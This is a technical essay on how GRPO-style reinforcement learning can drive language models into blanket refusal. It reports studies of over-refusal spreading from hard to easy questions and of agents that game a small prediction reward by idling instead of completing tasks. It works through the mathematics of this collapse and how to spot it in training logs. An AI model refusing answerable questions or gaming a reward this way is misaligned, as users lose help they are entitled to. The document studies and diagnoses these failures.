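In their simplified model, an action can persist against its own reward. If an action has probability $y$ and raises the risk of failure by $\rho$, its own reward pushes against it with strength $\rho\,y(1-y)$. With $\rho=0.5$ and a constant push of 0.08 in its favour from similar situations, the two balance at $y=0.2$ and $y=0.8$. If the probability starts below 0.8, it settles at 0.2, but above 0.8 the correction is too weak to stop it rising towards 1. If the harmful action is refusing an easy question, justified refusals of hard questions can supply the push. A model that already refuses often would then be at greater risk of collapsing into refusal.

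Spillover can also reduce the variety of correct answers. In *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a toy image classifier only on Persian cats and found that its accuracy on Siamese cats fell, and fell faster when the two classes were more strongly coupled. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) derives a threshold in the number of training problems for collapse in models that reward their own majority answers. Bottman and Oblomkov explain that with more problems, each one is learned more slowly, while a direction that all of them share grows at the same rate as before. Neither study concerns refusal, but in both the danger comes from what the problems have in common.

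Studies of safety training provide more direct evidence about ordinary refusals, though not about group-relative updates. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that strengthening any of the refusal-related directions it tested in a model's activations increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. The gap between the two refusal rates was widest at intermediate strengths and closed as the intervention grew stronger. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports that the harmless requests a safety-trained model rejects lie closer, in its internal representations, to innocent wording from harmful training examples than the requests it accepts do.

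Shared wording probably explains only part of the connection. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) compares gradients from 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, using the same set of refusals for both. The gradients from harmful prompts remained concentrated in a few directions even after the researchers accounted for the shared refusals and the average gradient. The spillover from one refusal to another may therefore depend on the kind of prompt as well as the wording of the refusal. If so, a coupling measured between hard and easy factual questions might not hold between dangerous and harmless requests.

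## Why a collapsed model rarely recovers

A collapsed model usually keeps refusing even when it could still answer correctly and would get a higher reward for doing so. One reason is that it almost never samples an attempt, so training has nothing to reinforce. The other is that even the exact gradient, which needs no samples, would barely move the model back towards answering.

### Groups with no attempts

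If the answer rate on a prompt is $x$, a group of $G$ responses contains no attempt with probability $(1-x)^G$. At an answer rate of 1 percent, that happens in 92 percent of groups of eight. Such a group is homogeneous, so the model learns nothing from the prompt. Larger groups only postpone the problem:

| Answer rate | No attempt in a group of 8 | In a group of 64 | In a group of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
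| 10% | 43% | 0.1% | almost never |
| 1% | 92% | 53% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 94% | 77% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 97% |

In one seed of Che and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter experiment, the median probability of answering an easy question ended at about 0.0000005, or one attempt in two million samples.

A rare attempt to answer also has to succeed. With mean-only advantages, a group of eight and an error penalty of 4.5, a correct answer among seven refusals has an advantage of 0.875, and a wrong one has an advantage of −3.94, so one error cancels four and a half successes. On a question the model gets right 95 percent of the time, the average advantage of such an attempt is still positive, at 0.63, but a run may take a very long time to sample enough attempts for their advantages to average out.

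Safety training has the same difficulty. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) shows that if each response is safe with probability $p$, a group of $G$ responses contains both safe and unsafe ones with probability $1-p^G-(1-p)^G$. The safety signal therefore fades as the model becomes consistently safe or consistently unsafe. On harmless prompts, refusals and helpful answers are both safe. If the reward scores only safety, a group with four of each receives identical rewards, and GRPO cannot favour the helpful answers.

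Any option that starts out rare has this problem, including abstention. *Mem-π* (2026) trains a model to decide when to generate a memory for a task and when to abstain. When the model started out abstaining about 50 percent of the time, its abstention rate settled within roughly 100 training steps. When it started near zero, the rate climbed slowly to about 21 percent and never reached the rate of the model that started at 50 percent.

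### Saturation

Larger groups and more samples bring the update closer to the exact gradient, but the exact gradient also shrinks as attempts become rare. When the choice is between attempting and the safe response, the gradient changes the log-odds of attempting at the rate $x(1-x)\Delta$, where $x$ is the probability of attempting and $\Delta$ is the payoff gap. Suppose answering earns 0.725 more than abstaining, as on the easy questions in the earlier mixture. Returning to an answer rate of 50 percent then takes about 18 units of time from 10 percent, 149 from 1 percent, 1,400 from 0.1 percent and 2.8 million from 0.00005 percent. Under the replicator equation, which lacks the extra factor $x(1-x)$, the return from 0.00005 percent would take about 20.

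Arora and colleagues prove a more general version for three outcomes: success pays 1, a fallback pays $c$ and an error pays 0. Let $p_S$, $p_F$ and $p_E$ be their probabilities, and let $g_S$, $g_F$ and $g_E$ be the average gradients of the log-probability of responses with each outcome. The gradient of an outcome's probability is $p_o g_o$, so the gradient of the expected reward is $p_S g_S + c\,p_F g_F$. The three probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients cancel:

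$$p_S g_S+p_F g_F+p_E g_E=0.$$

Using this to eliminate the fallback term gives

$$\nabla J=(1-c)\,p_S\,g_S-c\,p_E\,g_E.$$

Each remaining term contains the probability of an outcome other than the fallback. If the $g$'s have bounded size, the size of the whole gradient is at most a constant times $1-p_F$. When a model falls back 99.9 percent of the time, its gradient is at most a thousandth of that constant. The constant depends on the maximum response length and on how strongly the weights can affect the model's outputs.

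The same bound applies near certain success, where slow learning does no harm. The proof covers the exact gradient on one prompt, and Arora and colleagues leave sampled gradients to future work. (Their remedy, GracefulRL, changes the objective so that the vanishing factor cancels.)

Wrong answers can make recovery harder. In an example from Mei and Osband, three options have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, which could stand for a correct answer, a safe response and a wrong answer. When the safe response is already dominant, the few wrong answers pull the average reward below 0.9, so the safe response scores above average and training reinforces it. The correct answer scores higher still, but its low probability makes its update small. Its probability rises relative to the safe response's only if correct answers are at least four times as common as wrong ones. Starting from 1 percent correct, 5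 percent safe and 94 percent wrong, the policy first moved towards the safe response and then needed more than 7,000 iterations to move away from it, even with exact gradients.

AdamW may offset some of this slowness. Fontana and colleagues found it largely insensitive to the reward's scale, so it should also partly compensate for a gradient that is small on every prompt. But it cannot create a signal from homogeneous groups, and if other prompts still produce large gradients, those determine how much it scales its updates. It also enlarges small updates towards refusal as much as small updates away from it.

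### Why the KL anchor does not pull the model back

One might expect the KL anchor to pull harder as the answer rate falls. Che and colleagues show why it doesn't. Let $z$ be the log-odds of answering, $z_0$ its starting value and $\sigma(z)=x$ the answer rate. For this two-way choice, the derivative of the KL divergence with respect to the answer rate is $z-z_0$, which does grow as the policy moves away. But training changes $z$, and a small change in $z$ changes the answer rate by only $\sigma'(z)=x(1-x)$ times as much. The anchor's gradient is therefore

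$$\frac{d}{dz}\mathrm{KL}=\sigma'(z)\,(z-z_0).$$

The reward gradient also contains the factor $\sigma'(z)$. As the answer rate falls, $\sigma'(z)$ shrinks in proportion to that rate, while the distance $z-z_0$ grows only logarithmically, so the product of the two tends to zero.

The earlier mixture of easy and hard questions, in which answering loses 2.355 on average, gives a sense of the sizes. Suppose one shared bias controls every answer, the model starts by answering 88 percent of the time, and the anchor's strength is 0.01:

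| Answer rate | Distance from the start, in log-odds | Reward's push on the bias | Anchor's pull back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | −0.59 | +0.0050 |
| 10% | 4.2 | −0.21 | +0.0038 |
| 1% | 6.6 | −0.023 | +0.00065 |
| 0.01% | 11.2 | −0.00024 | +0.000011 |

The pull back grows from under 1 percent of the push to almost 5 percent, but both become tiny long before they balance. Che and colleagues calculated that, with the same anchor strength and milder losses, the two balance at an answer rate of about $10^{-13}$.

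The anchor's penalty for blanket refusal is also limited. If a model starts out answering 88 percent of questions, its divergence from the starting policy levels off at $\log(1/0.12)\approx2.1$ as refusal becomes certain. At a strength of 0.01, the anchor subtracts at most 0.021 from the reward, while wrong answers subtract about 2.07 per question from the starting policy's reward. The reverse KL divergence, which swaps the two policies, has no such limit.

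In a full language model, the KL penalty also covers the wording of responses. Che and colleagues split the KL divergence into three parts: the divergence in the decision to answer or refuse; the divergence in the wording of answers, weighted by how often the model answers; and the divergence in the wording of refusals, weighted by how often it refuses. If training has changed the wording of answers more than that of refusals, answering incurs a larger penalty, so the KL penalty also pushes the model towards refusing. This effect was very small in their simulations.

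They also measured both gradients at the end of the 1.5-billion-parameter runs, on a fixed batch of prompts:

| Run | Norm of the reward gradient | Norm of the anchor's gradient on the decision to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed, seed 1 | 0 | $6\times10^{-13}$ |
| Collapsed, seed 2 | 0 | $1.8\times10^{-10}$ |
| Collapsed, seed 3 | 0 | $2.6\times10^{-13}$ |

In the control, which removed the hard questions' reward signal, the norm of the reward gradient at the same step was 108. Homogeneous groups produce a reward gradient of exactly zero. The anchor gradients were tiny but nonzero, as expected from saturation.

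### A reward curve that looks like progress

Mean reward rises during the collapse, because the model gives fewer wrong answers.

The shape of the curve follows from the single-bias example. Let $L$ be the average loss per question, which is the mean reward with its sign reversed. If answering costs $|m|$ on average, then $L=|m|x$. Once $x$ is small, the ordinary gradient gives $\dot x\approx-|m|x^2$, and so

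$$\dot L\approx-L^2,\qquad L\approx\frac1t.$$

The size of the penalty drops out. A harsher penalty makes each answer more costly, but it also makes answers rarer by the same factor. Under the exact equation, the mixture with a loss of 2.355 develops as follows:

| Time | Answer rate | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | −2.07 |
| 10 | 11% | −0.26 |
| 100 | 0.47% | −0.011 |
| 1,000 | 0.043% | −0.0010 |

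Che and colleagues prove a version of this law for their shared readout, in which training can also learn to treat questions differently:

$$\frac{c_1}{t\log^2t}\;\le\;L(t)\;\le\;\frac{c_2}{t}.$$

The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the run. The law applies to exact gradients followed in very small steps, without division by the group's standard deviation. Such division makes the decay faster over part of the range. The law also requires that answering everything loses score on average, that the starting policy has a negative mean reward, and that the anchor offsets at most half of the reward gradient. In the main simulation, the anchor never offset more than 0.8 percent of it. The law has further conditions on the readout, which the experimenters checked in each run, and it stops applying as the remaining attempts approach break-even. It describes the mean reward, not the answer rate,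 whose rate of decline can change during the run.

The simulations agree well with the law. If the loss were exactly proportional to $1/t$, $L \times t$ would stay constant. Instead it fell from 0.71 at time 100 to 0.57 at 300, 0.51 at 1,000 and 0.32 at 6,000, so the loss fell slightly faster than $1/t$.

There is less evidence from language models. Che and colleagues tested the upper bound by training only a four-parameter readout on a signal from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which let them compute the loss exactly. The bound held in every seed. When they trained all the weights, mean reward rose over the first measurement window in two of three seeds, and the third run had collapsed before the window ended. Those runs collapsed within ten steps, so a developer watching the log would probably have seen a quick jump towards zero and then a flat line, rather than a long $1/t$ curve.

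### Warning signs in training logs

A mean reward that rises to zero from below and stays there is a reason to check for collapse. A model that refuses every question scores zero, and one that can identify the questions it usually gets right should score higher. In the mixture above, the best policy earns 0.145 per question. The error rate doesn't help detect a collapse, because it falls to zero when the model stops answering. The KL divergence may also look reassuring, because the part that comes from the decision to answer levels off.

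The most direct sign of collapse is the answer rate, broken down by how often the starting model answered each question correctly. An overall rate of 20 percent could come from a model that answers only the fifth of the questions it should, or from one that answers every question a fifth of the time. Where possible, it is better to calculate this rate from the model's token probabilities than to count sampled attempts. A model that abstains in all eight sampled attempts could have an answer rate of 1 percent or one in a million, but under the ordinary gradient, recovery from the lower rate takes roughly 10,000 times as long.

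A second sign is the share of homogeneous groups, which He and colleagues call the Advantage Collapse Rate. A group counts as homogeneous if the standard deviation of its rewards is below a threshold, typically $10^{-6}$. GRPO already computes this standard deviation, so tracking the rate takes almost no extra computation. Across 245 configurations that varied model size, problem difficulty and group size, the rate early in training explained 62 percent of the variation in final accuracy.

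Those runs had no abstention option, so the correlation may not hold for refusal. Mastery also raises the rate, but developers can distinguish it from refusal by counting all-correct, all-wrong and all-abstaining groups separately.

Forced-answer accuracy then shows whether the refusals are justified. Taken together, the measurements should look like this:

| Measurement | Justified abstention | Collapse |
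|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | Rises and can pass zero | Rises towards zero and stalls |
| Answer rate on questions the starting model usually got right | Stays high | Falls along with the rate on hard questions |
| Homogeneous groups | Many all-correct on easy questions, all-abstaining on hard ones | All-abstaining on both |
| Forced-answer accuracy on declined questions | Below Chow's threshold | Above it on many questions |

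Sampling 256 forced answers per question takes a lot of compute, so a small fixed set of questions is the practical choice. The evaluations also need to be frequent, because running one every 100 steps would have missed the whole collapse in the runs of Che and colleagues.

### Why discarding homogeneous groups does not help

DAPO's filter replaces homogeneous groups with new samples. Che and colleagues prove that this does not change the expected push from the reward per response sampled, even though it seems to address the sampling problem.

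Let $s$ be the chance that a group has unequal rewards, and let $\bar g$ be the average update from such a group. GRPO samples $G$ responses and moves the policy by $s\bar g$ on average, since the other groups contribute nothing. DAPO moves it by $\bar g$ but must sample $G/s$ responses to find a usable group. Dividing movement by cost gives the same result for both:

$$\frac{s\,\bar g}{G}=\frac{\bar g}{G/s}.$$

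With groups of eight and an answer rate of 0.1 percent, about one group in 125 contains an attempt. DAPO's filtering therefore makes the average update about 125 times as large, but each update needs about 125 times as many samples. If the average update moves the model towards refusal, the answer rate falls as far as it would without filtering for the same number of samples, but in far fewer optimizer steps. If the average update moves the model towards answering, recovery still takes as many samples as it would without filtering.

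The result holds on average over many samples, and only for filters that discard groups with zero gradient. A filter that also removes groups with a small but nonzero signal can change the push, and so can DAPO's other modifications, such as its looser clipping. The result also doesn't apply to the KL term, which acts once per optimizer step, so in this example the filter makes it 125 times weaker per sample. The published DAPO method has no KL term.

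Real systems also cap the number of extra samples. Once attempts become too rare to fill a batch within the cap, training stalls. Che and colleagues had this problem when they tried to compare the two methods using answers from a real model. Homogeneous groups used up the sampling budget at the first step, so the support for the result comes from the proof and exact calculations.

### Recovery from the plateau

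In theory, a collapsed model can recover. On a question worth answering, the reward gradient still points towards answering, however small it is. The shared readout also keeps learning to tell questions apart, so a growing share of the few remaining attempts falls on easy ones. In the mixture, once the answer rate on easy questions is about 17 times the rate on hard ones, the average reward for attempting exceeds the reward for refusing, and the updates to the shared bias start to favour answering.

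This can take extremely long. In one simulation with an error penalty of 4.5, mean reward rose above zero at about time 11,500. A user who always received the model's more likely choice would have seen nothing but refusals until some time between 30,000 and 50,000. Small changes in the penalty had enormous effects:

| Quality of the model's internal evidence | First answers at penalties up to 3.5 | At penalty 4 | At penalty 4.5 |
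|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | by time 10 | after 10 million | after 10 million |
| Medium | by time 10 | 21,000 | 33,000 |
| Strong | by time 10 | 7,400 | after 10 million |

Practice is unlikely to shorten the wait, because a model that seldom answers gets little practice. In another simulation, the model could improve its accuracy to as much as 95 percent, but average accuracy had risen by only 0.5 percentage points by the time its mean reward reached zero. Accuracy needed to rise by 27 points to make answering every question worthwhile.

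The single run with a 7-billion-parameter model is the main experimental evidence of recovery. The model's median answer probability on easy questions fell within ten steps and stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 more. Between the measurements at steps 6,310 and 7,943, the model began to answer again. The median ended at 1.0 and the norm of the reward gradient at 131. The mean answer probability was only 0.65, however, which is consistent with the model answering about two thirds of the questions and still refusing the rest.

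None of the three smaller-model runs recovered within 8,000 steps. One likely reason is that they had fallen further than the larger model. Their final medians were between about 0.0000004 and 0.000016, at least six times lower than the larger model's plateau and, in two seeds, more than 100 times lower. The larger model may also have had a better internal signal of which questions it could answer. Because the larger model was run with only one seed, the experiment cannot separate these explanations or show how often such a recovery happens.

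## What dividing by the group's standard deviation changes

Most of the results so far concern training that only subtracts the group's mean reward. Standard GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. When every response is either right or wrong, this division changes how fast a model learns from a prompt but not the direction it moves in. When abstention adds a third reward value, the division can also reverse that direction.

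### One attempt among seven abstentions

Take a group of eight in which one response attempts the question and seven abstain. Let $r$ be the attempt's reward, which is 1 if it is right and $-\lambda$ if it is wrong. The group's mean is $r/8$, so the attempt lies $7r/8$ from the mean, and the standard deviation is $|r|\sqrt7/8$. The attempt's advantage is therefore

$$\frac{7r/8}{|r|\sqrt7/8}=\pm\sqrt7\approx\pm2.65,$$

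with a plus sign for a right answer and a minus sign for a wrong one. The error penalty has cancelled out. With mean-only advantages, the attempt would get 0.875 if right and $-0.875\lambda$ if wrong, so a harsher penalty would still count for more.

If the attempt has a chance $q$ of being right, its average advantage is $\sqrt7\,(2q-1)$ with the division and $\tfrac78[(1+\lambda)q-\lambda]$ without it. The first expression changes sign at $q=1/2$, which is Chow's threshold for a penalty of 1. Che and colleagues therefore say that rare attempts face an effective penalty of one, whatever penalty the developer chose. (The exception is a penalty of zero, where a wrong answer ties with abstaining and the group is homogeneous.)

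At a penalty of 4.5, Chow's threshold is about 82 percent, and the average advantage of the lone attempt is as follows:

| Chance of being right | Mean only | With the division |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −2.49 | −1.06 |
| 60% | −1.05 | +0.53 |
| 70% | −0.57 | +1.06 |
| 90% | +0.39 | +2.12 |

At 60 and 70 percent, answering lowers the score on average. Mean-only training discourages it, but standard GRPO encourages it. In this range, dividing by the standard deviation produces the confident errors that the penalty was supposed to prevent.

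For penalties below 1, the division raises the threshold to one half and so favours abstaining. At a penalty of 0.25, a question with a 30 percent chance of success is worth attempting, because an attempt earns 0.125 on average. Yet a lone attempt in a group of eight has an average advantage of −1.06. Averaged over all possible groups of eight, the update favours abstaining at every answer rate. Standard GRPO can therefore cause a true collapse on a single prompt with fixed payoffs, even though the simple payoff comparison rules this out.

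The same arithmetic applies to refusals scored by a learned reward model. The earlier example, with scores of 1 for a good answer, 0.5 for a refusal and −2 for a botched answer, is equivalent to a penalty of 5. When attempts are rare, dividing by the standard deviation lowers its threshold from 83 percent to 50 percent.

### Answer rates above and below 1/G

The penalty matters again when a group contains both right and wrong answers. With one right answer, one wrong answer and six abstentions, the two answers' advantages add up to zero at a penalty of 1 and to −1.67 at a penalty of 4.5. If both answers are right or both are wrong, the advantages are the same for every penalty. Groups with both right and wrong answers are common only if a typical group contains several answers, that is, if the answer rate $x$ is well above $1/G$.

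Che and colleagues derive the average push on the log-odds of answering in each case. Here $m=(1+\lambda)q-\lambda$ is again the average gain from answering, and $M=q+(1-q)\lambda^2$ is the average squared reward of an attempt. The last column shows how the average loss per question shrinks during a collapse.

| Method and answer rate | Push on the log-odds | Loss over time |
|---|---|---|
| Mean only, any low rate | $x\,m$ | about $1/t$ |
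| GRPO, low but well above $1/G$ | $m\sqrt{x/M}$ | about $1/t^2$ |
| GRPO, well below $1/G$ | $x(2q-1)\sqrt{G-1}$ | about $1/t$ |

The middle row comes from dividing $xm$ by the standard deviation of a large group, which is about $\sqrt{xM}$. The push then shrinks only as the square root of the answer rate. At low answer rates, $\dot x$ is roughly $x$ times the push, so it is proportional to $-x^{3/2}$. Under that equation $1/\sqrt x$ grows linearly in $t$, so $x$ falls as $1/t^2$ instead of $1/t$.

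In a simulation with groups of 256, the loss fell as $t^{-1.49}$ without the division and $t^{-2.50}$ with it. Both declines are steeper than the theory predicts for the long run, but the exponents differ by 1.01, close to the predicted 1.

On hard questions, the division speeds up collapse when groups are large. Take a question with a 30 percent chance of success and a penalty of 4.5. At the same learning rate, the answer rate takes about 32 units of time to fall from 10 to 1 percent with mean-only advantages, and about 18 with the division in very large groups. In groups of eight, however, $1/G$ is 12.5 percent, which leaves hardly any range of answer rates where the division speeds up collapse. At answer rates below $1/G$, the division makes the push on this question less than half as strong.

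The division also limits how much a harsher penalty speeds up the fall. With groups of 256 and an answer rate of 5 percent, raising the penalty from 1 to 50 on the same 30 percent question roughly doubles the push. Without the division, the push grows about 87-fold.

Between one half and Chow's threshold, the pushes above and below $1/G$ point in opposite directions. Frequent attempts become rarer and rare attempts become more frequent, so the answer rate settles in between. At a penalty of 4.5, averaging over the possible groups gives these resting points:

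| Chance of being right | Best answer rate | Groups of 8 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | about 21% | about 2% |
| 70% | 0% | about 72% | about 6% |

Developers usually choose the group size based on cost and noise, but here it also determines how often the model answers questions it should decline.

These resting points assume that each question has its own setting. When questions share weights, the division also changes how strongly hard questions affect easy ones. In the earlier mixture of easy and hard questions, a spillover of about 0.06 was enough for refusal to spread to the easy ones. If attempts are rare on every question and GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the ratio of the upward push from the easy questions to the downward push from the hard ones is 0.18 to 0.40, so refusal spreads only if the spillover exceeds 0.45.

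The division can also help keep a model answering easy questions when answer rates are high. In a group with seven right answers and one abstention, it changes the abstention's advantage from −0.875 to −2.65. In a hard question's group with two right answers, five wrong ones and one abstention, it lowers the abstention's advantage from +2.56 to +1.02. The division therefore makes the easy question's push against abstaining stronger than the hard question's push toward it, reversing their order. These calculations don't support treating the division as a general cause of refusal.

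### Tests on real questions

Che and colleagues tested the regimes on factual questions, using the same four-parameter readout as in their check of the $1/t$ law. They set the answer rate to values between 0.001 and 10 percent and measured the push for groups of 64 and 256 and penalties of 1, 4 and 9.

| Quantity | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Power of the answer rate in the push, with the division | 0.5 | 0.507 |
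| The same, with mean-only advantages | 1 | 0.951 |
| Factor by which the changeover point moves when groups grow from 64 to 256 | about 4 | 3.79 |

Below the changeover point, the penalty made no difference to the push at any answer rate tested, as the effective penalty of one requires.

These measurements support the formulas for the push but don't establish the full course of training. The experimenters couldn't compare the decay laws on this set of questions because the runs had no common period in which to fit both curves. Refusal spread in their full-model experiments without the division, but those experiments don't show whether a full language model trained with standard GRPO would over-answer between 50 and 82 percent. The two earlier projects that avoided runaway refusal don't answer this question either, because at their penalty of 1 the effective penalty equals the intended one.

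Bottman and Oblomkov also trained without the division, but they calculated how adding it would move their threshold. The shift depends on the group size and on how much success rates vary between problems. For their depth-2 logic model, whose attempts succeed 77 percent of the time, the threshold would fall from $pr/b=1$ to $pr/b=0.77$. There $r=b$, so a valid attempt earns no more reward than the safe response, which here is an unsupported claim.

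A lone attempt among seven safe responses shows why the threshold can fall so far. Its advantage is $+\sqrt7$ if it is valid and $r$ exceeds $b$ by any amount, and $-\sqrt7$ if it fails. At a success rate of 77 percent, its average advantage is clearly positive. An easy experiment would be to repeat the depth-2 runs at a ratio of 0.80 with the division included. All of them collapsed with mean-only advantages, but the division should favour honest attempts there.

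A right answer always earns more reward than an abstention, since $1+\lambda$ exceeds $\lambda$. If the threshold were at $r=b$, training would therefore favor answering at every finite penalty. But the calculation applies to one model's success rates. For a model that succeeds only 30 percent of the time, rare attempts would become even rarer at a payoff ratio well above 1.

### The same prediction for every choice

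In one documented collapse, the safe response was a fixed guess. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reason in words and then predict what percentage of people would choose each option in a choice between gambles (*Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*). A typical problem offers either $27 for certain or a gamble with a 90 percent chance of $25 and a 10 percent chance of $92.

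The training set had 13,102 problems, and the model produced 12 responses to each. The main reward was one minus the absolute difference between the predicted and actual shares, with up to 0.5 more for correct formatting. Under standard GRPO, the model settled into repeating the same reasoning on every problem, calculating the expected values of the two options and then predicting 50 percent for each.

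Zhu and colleagues tried rewards based on squared error and cross-entropy, and bonuses for varied predictions. None of these prevented the collapse, but removing the division by the standard deviation did. Without the division, training reduced the model's mean squared error on 1,462 unseen problems from 0.0694 to 0.0148, about the same as the 0.0144 from ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

They attribute the collapse to the extra weight that the division gives to problems where the responses get nearly the same score. If the true share is 50 percent, and eleven responses predict 50 and one predicts 60, the outlier's advantage is −0.09 without the division and −3.3 with it. The division also removes much of the difference in scale between reward functions, which may be why changing the reward didn't help.

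The paper gives no figures for the collapsed run and doesn't say how often the experimenters repeated it. Fifty percent was also the most common human response, so the data gave some reason to predict it. In another experiment, the experimenters replaced the human data with random numbers, and the model returned to predicting 50 percent even without the division. This was not a collapse in the strict sense, because nothing in the problems could predict the targets and 50 percent was the best constant guess.

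### Agents that become predictable

The clearest experimental evidence against dividing by the standard deviation comes from agents that learned to stay in familiar situations. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained Qwen3 models in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. The agent received 10 points for completing a task and nothing for failing. At each step, it also predicted its next observation and received 0.1 times the change in its prediction score since the previous step. These changes largely cancel over an episode, so this extra reward could add or subtract at most 0.1 points in total.

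This small reward came to dominate training. The models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters first reached zero success in validation after 30, 85 and 65 training steps, respectively. By the end, they predicted their observations perfectly and used all 50 permitted steps without completing the task. The title refers to an old puzzle about theories of the brain: why a creature that tries to minimize surprise doesn't simply stay in a dark room.

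The reason is similar to the cancellation with one attempt. If every episode in a group fails, the task reward is the same for all of them. Let $s_i$ be the prediction score of sample $i$ and $k$ the coefficient on it. If these scores account for nearly all the remaining variation, the advantage is

$$\frac{k(s_i-\bar s)}{k\,\sigma_s}=\frac{s_i-\bar s}{\sigma_s},$$

where $\bar s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores. The coefficient cancels, so making the reward smaller doesn't make it safer. Runs with coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 all collapsed, with the largest advantages between about 7 and 9. Without the division, the advantages were about 0.1. (Every step counts as a separate sample in this setup, so a group can contain about 200 of them, and advantages can be much larger than in a group of eight.)

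Wang then varied the ingredients separately. The table gives the success rates of the trained 4-billion-parameter models on 140 games:

| Prediction reward | Division | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 44.1% (mean of three seeds) |
| Yes | Yes | 0.7% |
| Yes | No | 52.9% |
| No | No | 57.9% |
| Yes | Yes, without the groups in which every episode failed | 40.7% |

Removing either the division or the groups it amplified prevented the collapse. A second seed with both the prediction reward and the division also collapsed, to 0 percent. Most of the other conditions had only one seed, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

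Tests with other algorithms suggest that the collapse comes specifically from dividing by each group's own standard deviation. GiGPO, a variant that also forms groups at individual steps but still divides this way, collapsed. PPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++ did not, although REINFORCE++ divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. That standard deviation reflects many groups, so dividing by it doesn't scale up the advantages as much in a group whose rewards barely vary.

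The division alone was not enough to cause complete collapse. When Wang replaced the prediction reward with random noise of the same variance, success in the validation runs fell to 23.4 percent, not zero. The agent could raise its prediction reward by behaving predictably, but it could not control the noise. Removing the division 70 steps after a run had collapsed was too late to restore success, which stayed at zero in all 11 later checks.

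A small preference for refusal could grow in the same way. Suppose that every attempt at a prompt fails and earns 0, while a rule about polite style gives refusals 0.01. In a group of four attempts and four refusals, the refusals' advantage is 0.005 without the division and 1 with it. Training on the prompt then favours refusal as strongly as if the bonus had been 10. The effect of a bonus therefore also depends on whether a developer adds it before or after the division.

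### Reasoning that becomes too short

Rewards for brevity can also push a model towards a low-effort response, although the division's role is less certain. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 15,000 mathematics problems for 1,200 steps, using standard GRPO with groups of 16. A correct answer earned 1 plus a bonus of up to 0.3 for being short. They varied $\beta$, the weight of a length term on wrong answers, and tested the models on 500 problems.

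| Run | Accuracy after training | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| $\beta=0$, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| $\beta=0$, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| $\beta=0.01$ | 65.8% | 901 |
| $\beta=0.05$ | 61.8% | 991 |
| $\beta=0.10$ | 66.2% | 1,453 |

The responses became too short for many of the problems, though they didn't shrink to nothing. A reward that penalized every response by up to 0.3 for length produced the shortest ones, at 561 tokens and 68 percent accuracy.

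Lee and colleagues attribute the effect to dividing by the group's standard deviation. When every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards differ only by length, so after the division even a tiny length term produces full-sized advantages. Wang found the same cancellation, but Lee and colleagues' experiments don't establish it as the cause, because every run used the division.

Their argument also has two errors. First, they claim that advantages grow without limit as two wrong answers approach the same length, but their own formula always gives two unequal rewards advantages of 1 and −1. Second, the reward as printed subtracts $\beta(1-\ell/L)$ for a wrong answer of length $\ell$, where $L$ is the maximum length. This penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones, so it should make wrong answers longer.

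A more plausible explanation is that in some groups every answer is correct. On a problem that the model solves 95 percent of the time, 44 percent of groups of 16 contain no mistakes. In those groups, rewards differ only because of the brevity bonus. Two correct answers that differ by 200 tokens differ in reward by about 0.007, but dividing by the group's standard deviation can turn such gaps into advantages of ordinary size. This pressure toward shorter answers was present in all five runs, including the one with $\beta=0$ that collapsed.

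Even so, the division doesn't make collapse inevitable. One run with $\beta=0$ remained fairly accurate. So did a method that kept the division but adjusted the brevity bonus during training, which reached 88.4 percent accuracy with 2,134 tokens.

### The case for dividing

The main argument for the division is that it speeds up training. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge et al., 2026) defends it as a form of adaptive gradient that gives faster convergence. With rewards of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the push on a question without the division is proportional to $q(1-q)$, which is very small when the model almost always fails. Dividing by the standard deviation, $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, raises the push to one proportional to $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$.

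For a question that the model solves 1 percent of the time, dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the push about ten times as strong in very large groups. Raising the success rate from 1 to 50 percent then takes about 20 units of time instead of 108. The benefit is smaller in groups of eight because most groups contain no success. When exactly one answer in a group succeeds, its advantage is 2.65 instead of 0.875, so learning is about three times as fast at first. AdamW can't provide the same benefit because it rescales the combined update, not each prompt's share of it.

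This argument holds for rewards with two values, because the division then never changes which responses score above average. It fails when the standard deviation depends on the outcome being scored. Under an error penalty, a lone wrong answer increases the group's spread more than a lone right answer does, so the division cancels exactly the difference the developer wanted the model to learn from. The argument also fails in Wang's experiments, because a minor reward provides all the variation.

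Bereket and Leskovec found the same problem in forecasting (*Uncalibrated Reasoning*, 2025). GRPO made models overconfident about outcomes that depend partly on chance, and removing the division corrected this.

The threshold of one half also applies to probability forecasts. Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance of happening and the reward is one minus the squared error. If all the forecasts in a group are close to some value $c$, a forecast that is higher by a small amount $\delta$ gains about $2(1-c)\delta$ when the event happens and loses about $2c\delta$ when it doesn't. The average gain is $2(0.7-c)\delta$, so mean-only training settles at the correct forecast of 70 percent. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the gain and the loss equally large. Since the higher forecast scores better 70 percent of the time, training keeps raising the forecast towards certainty.

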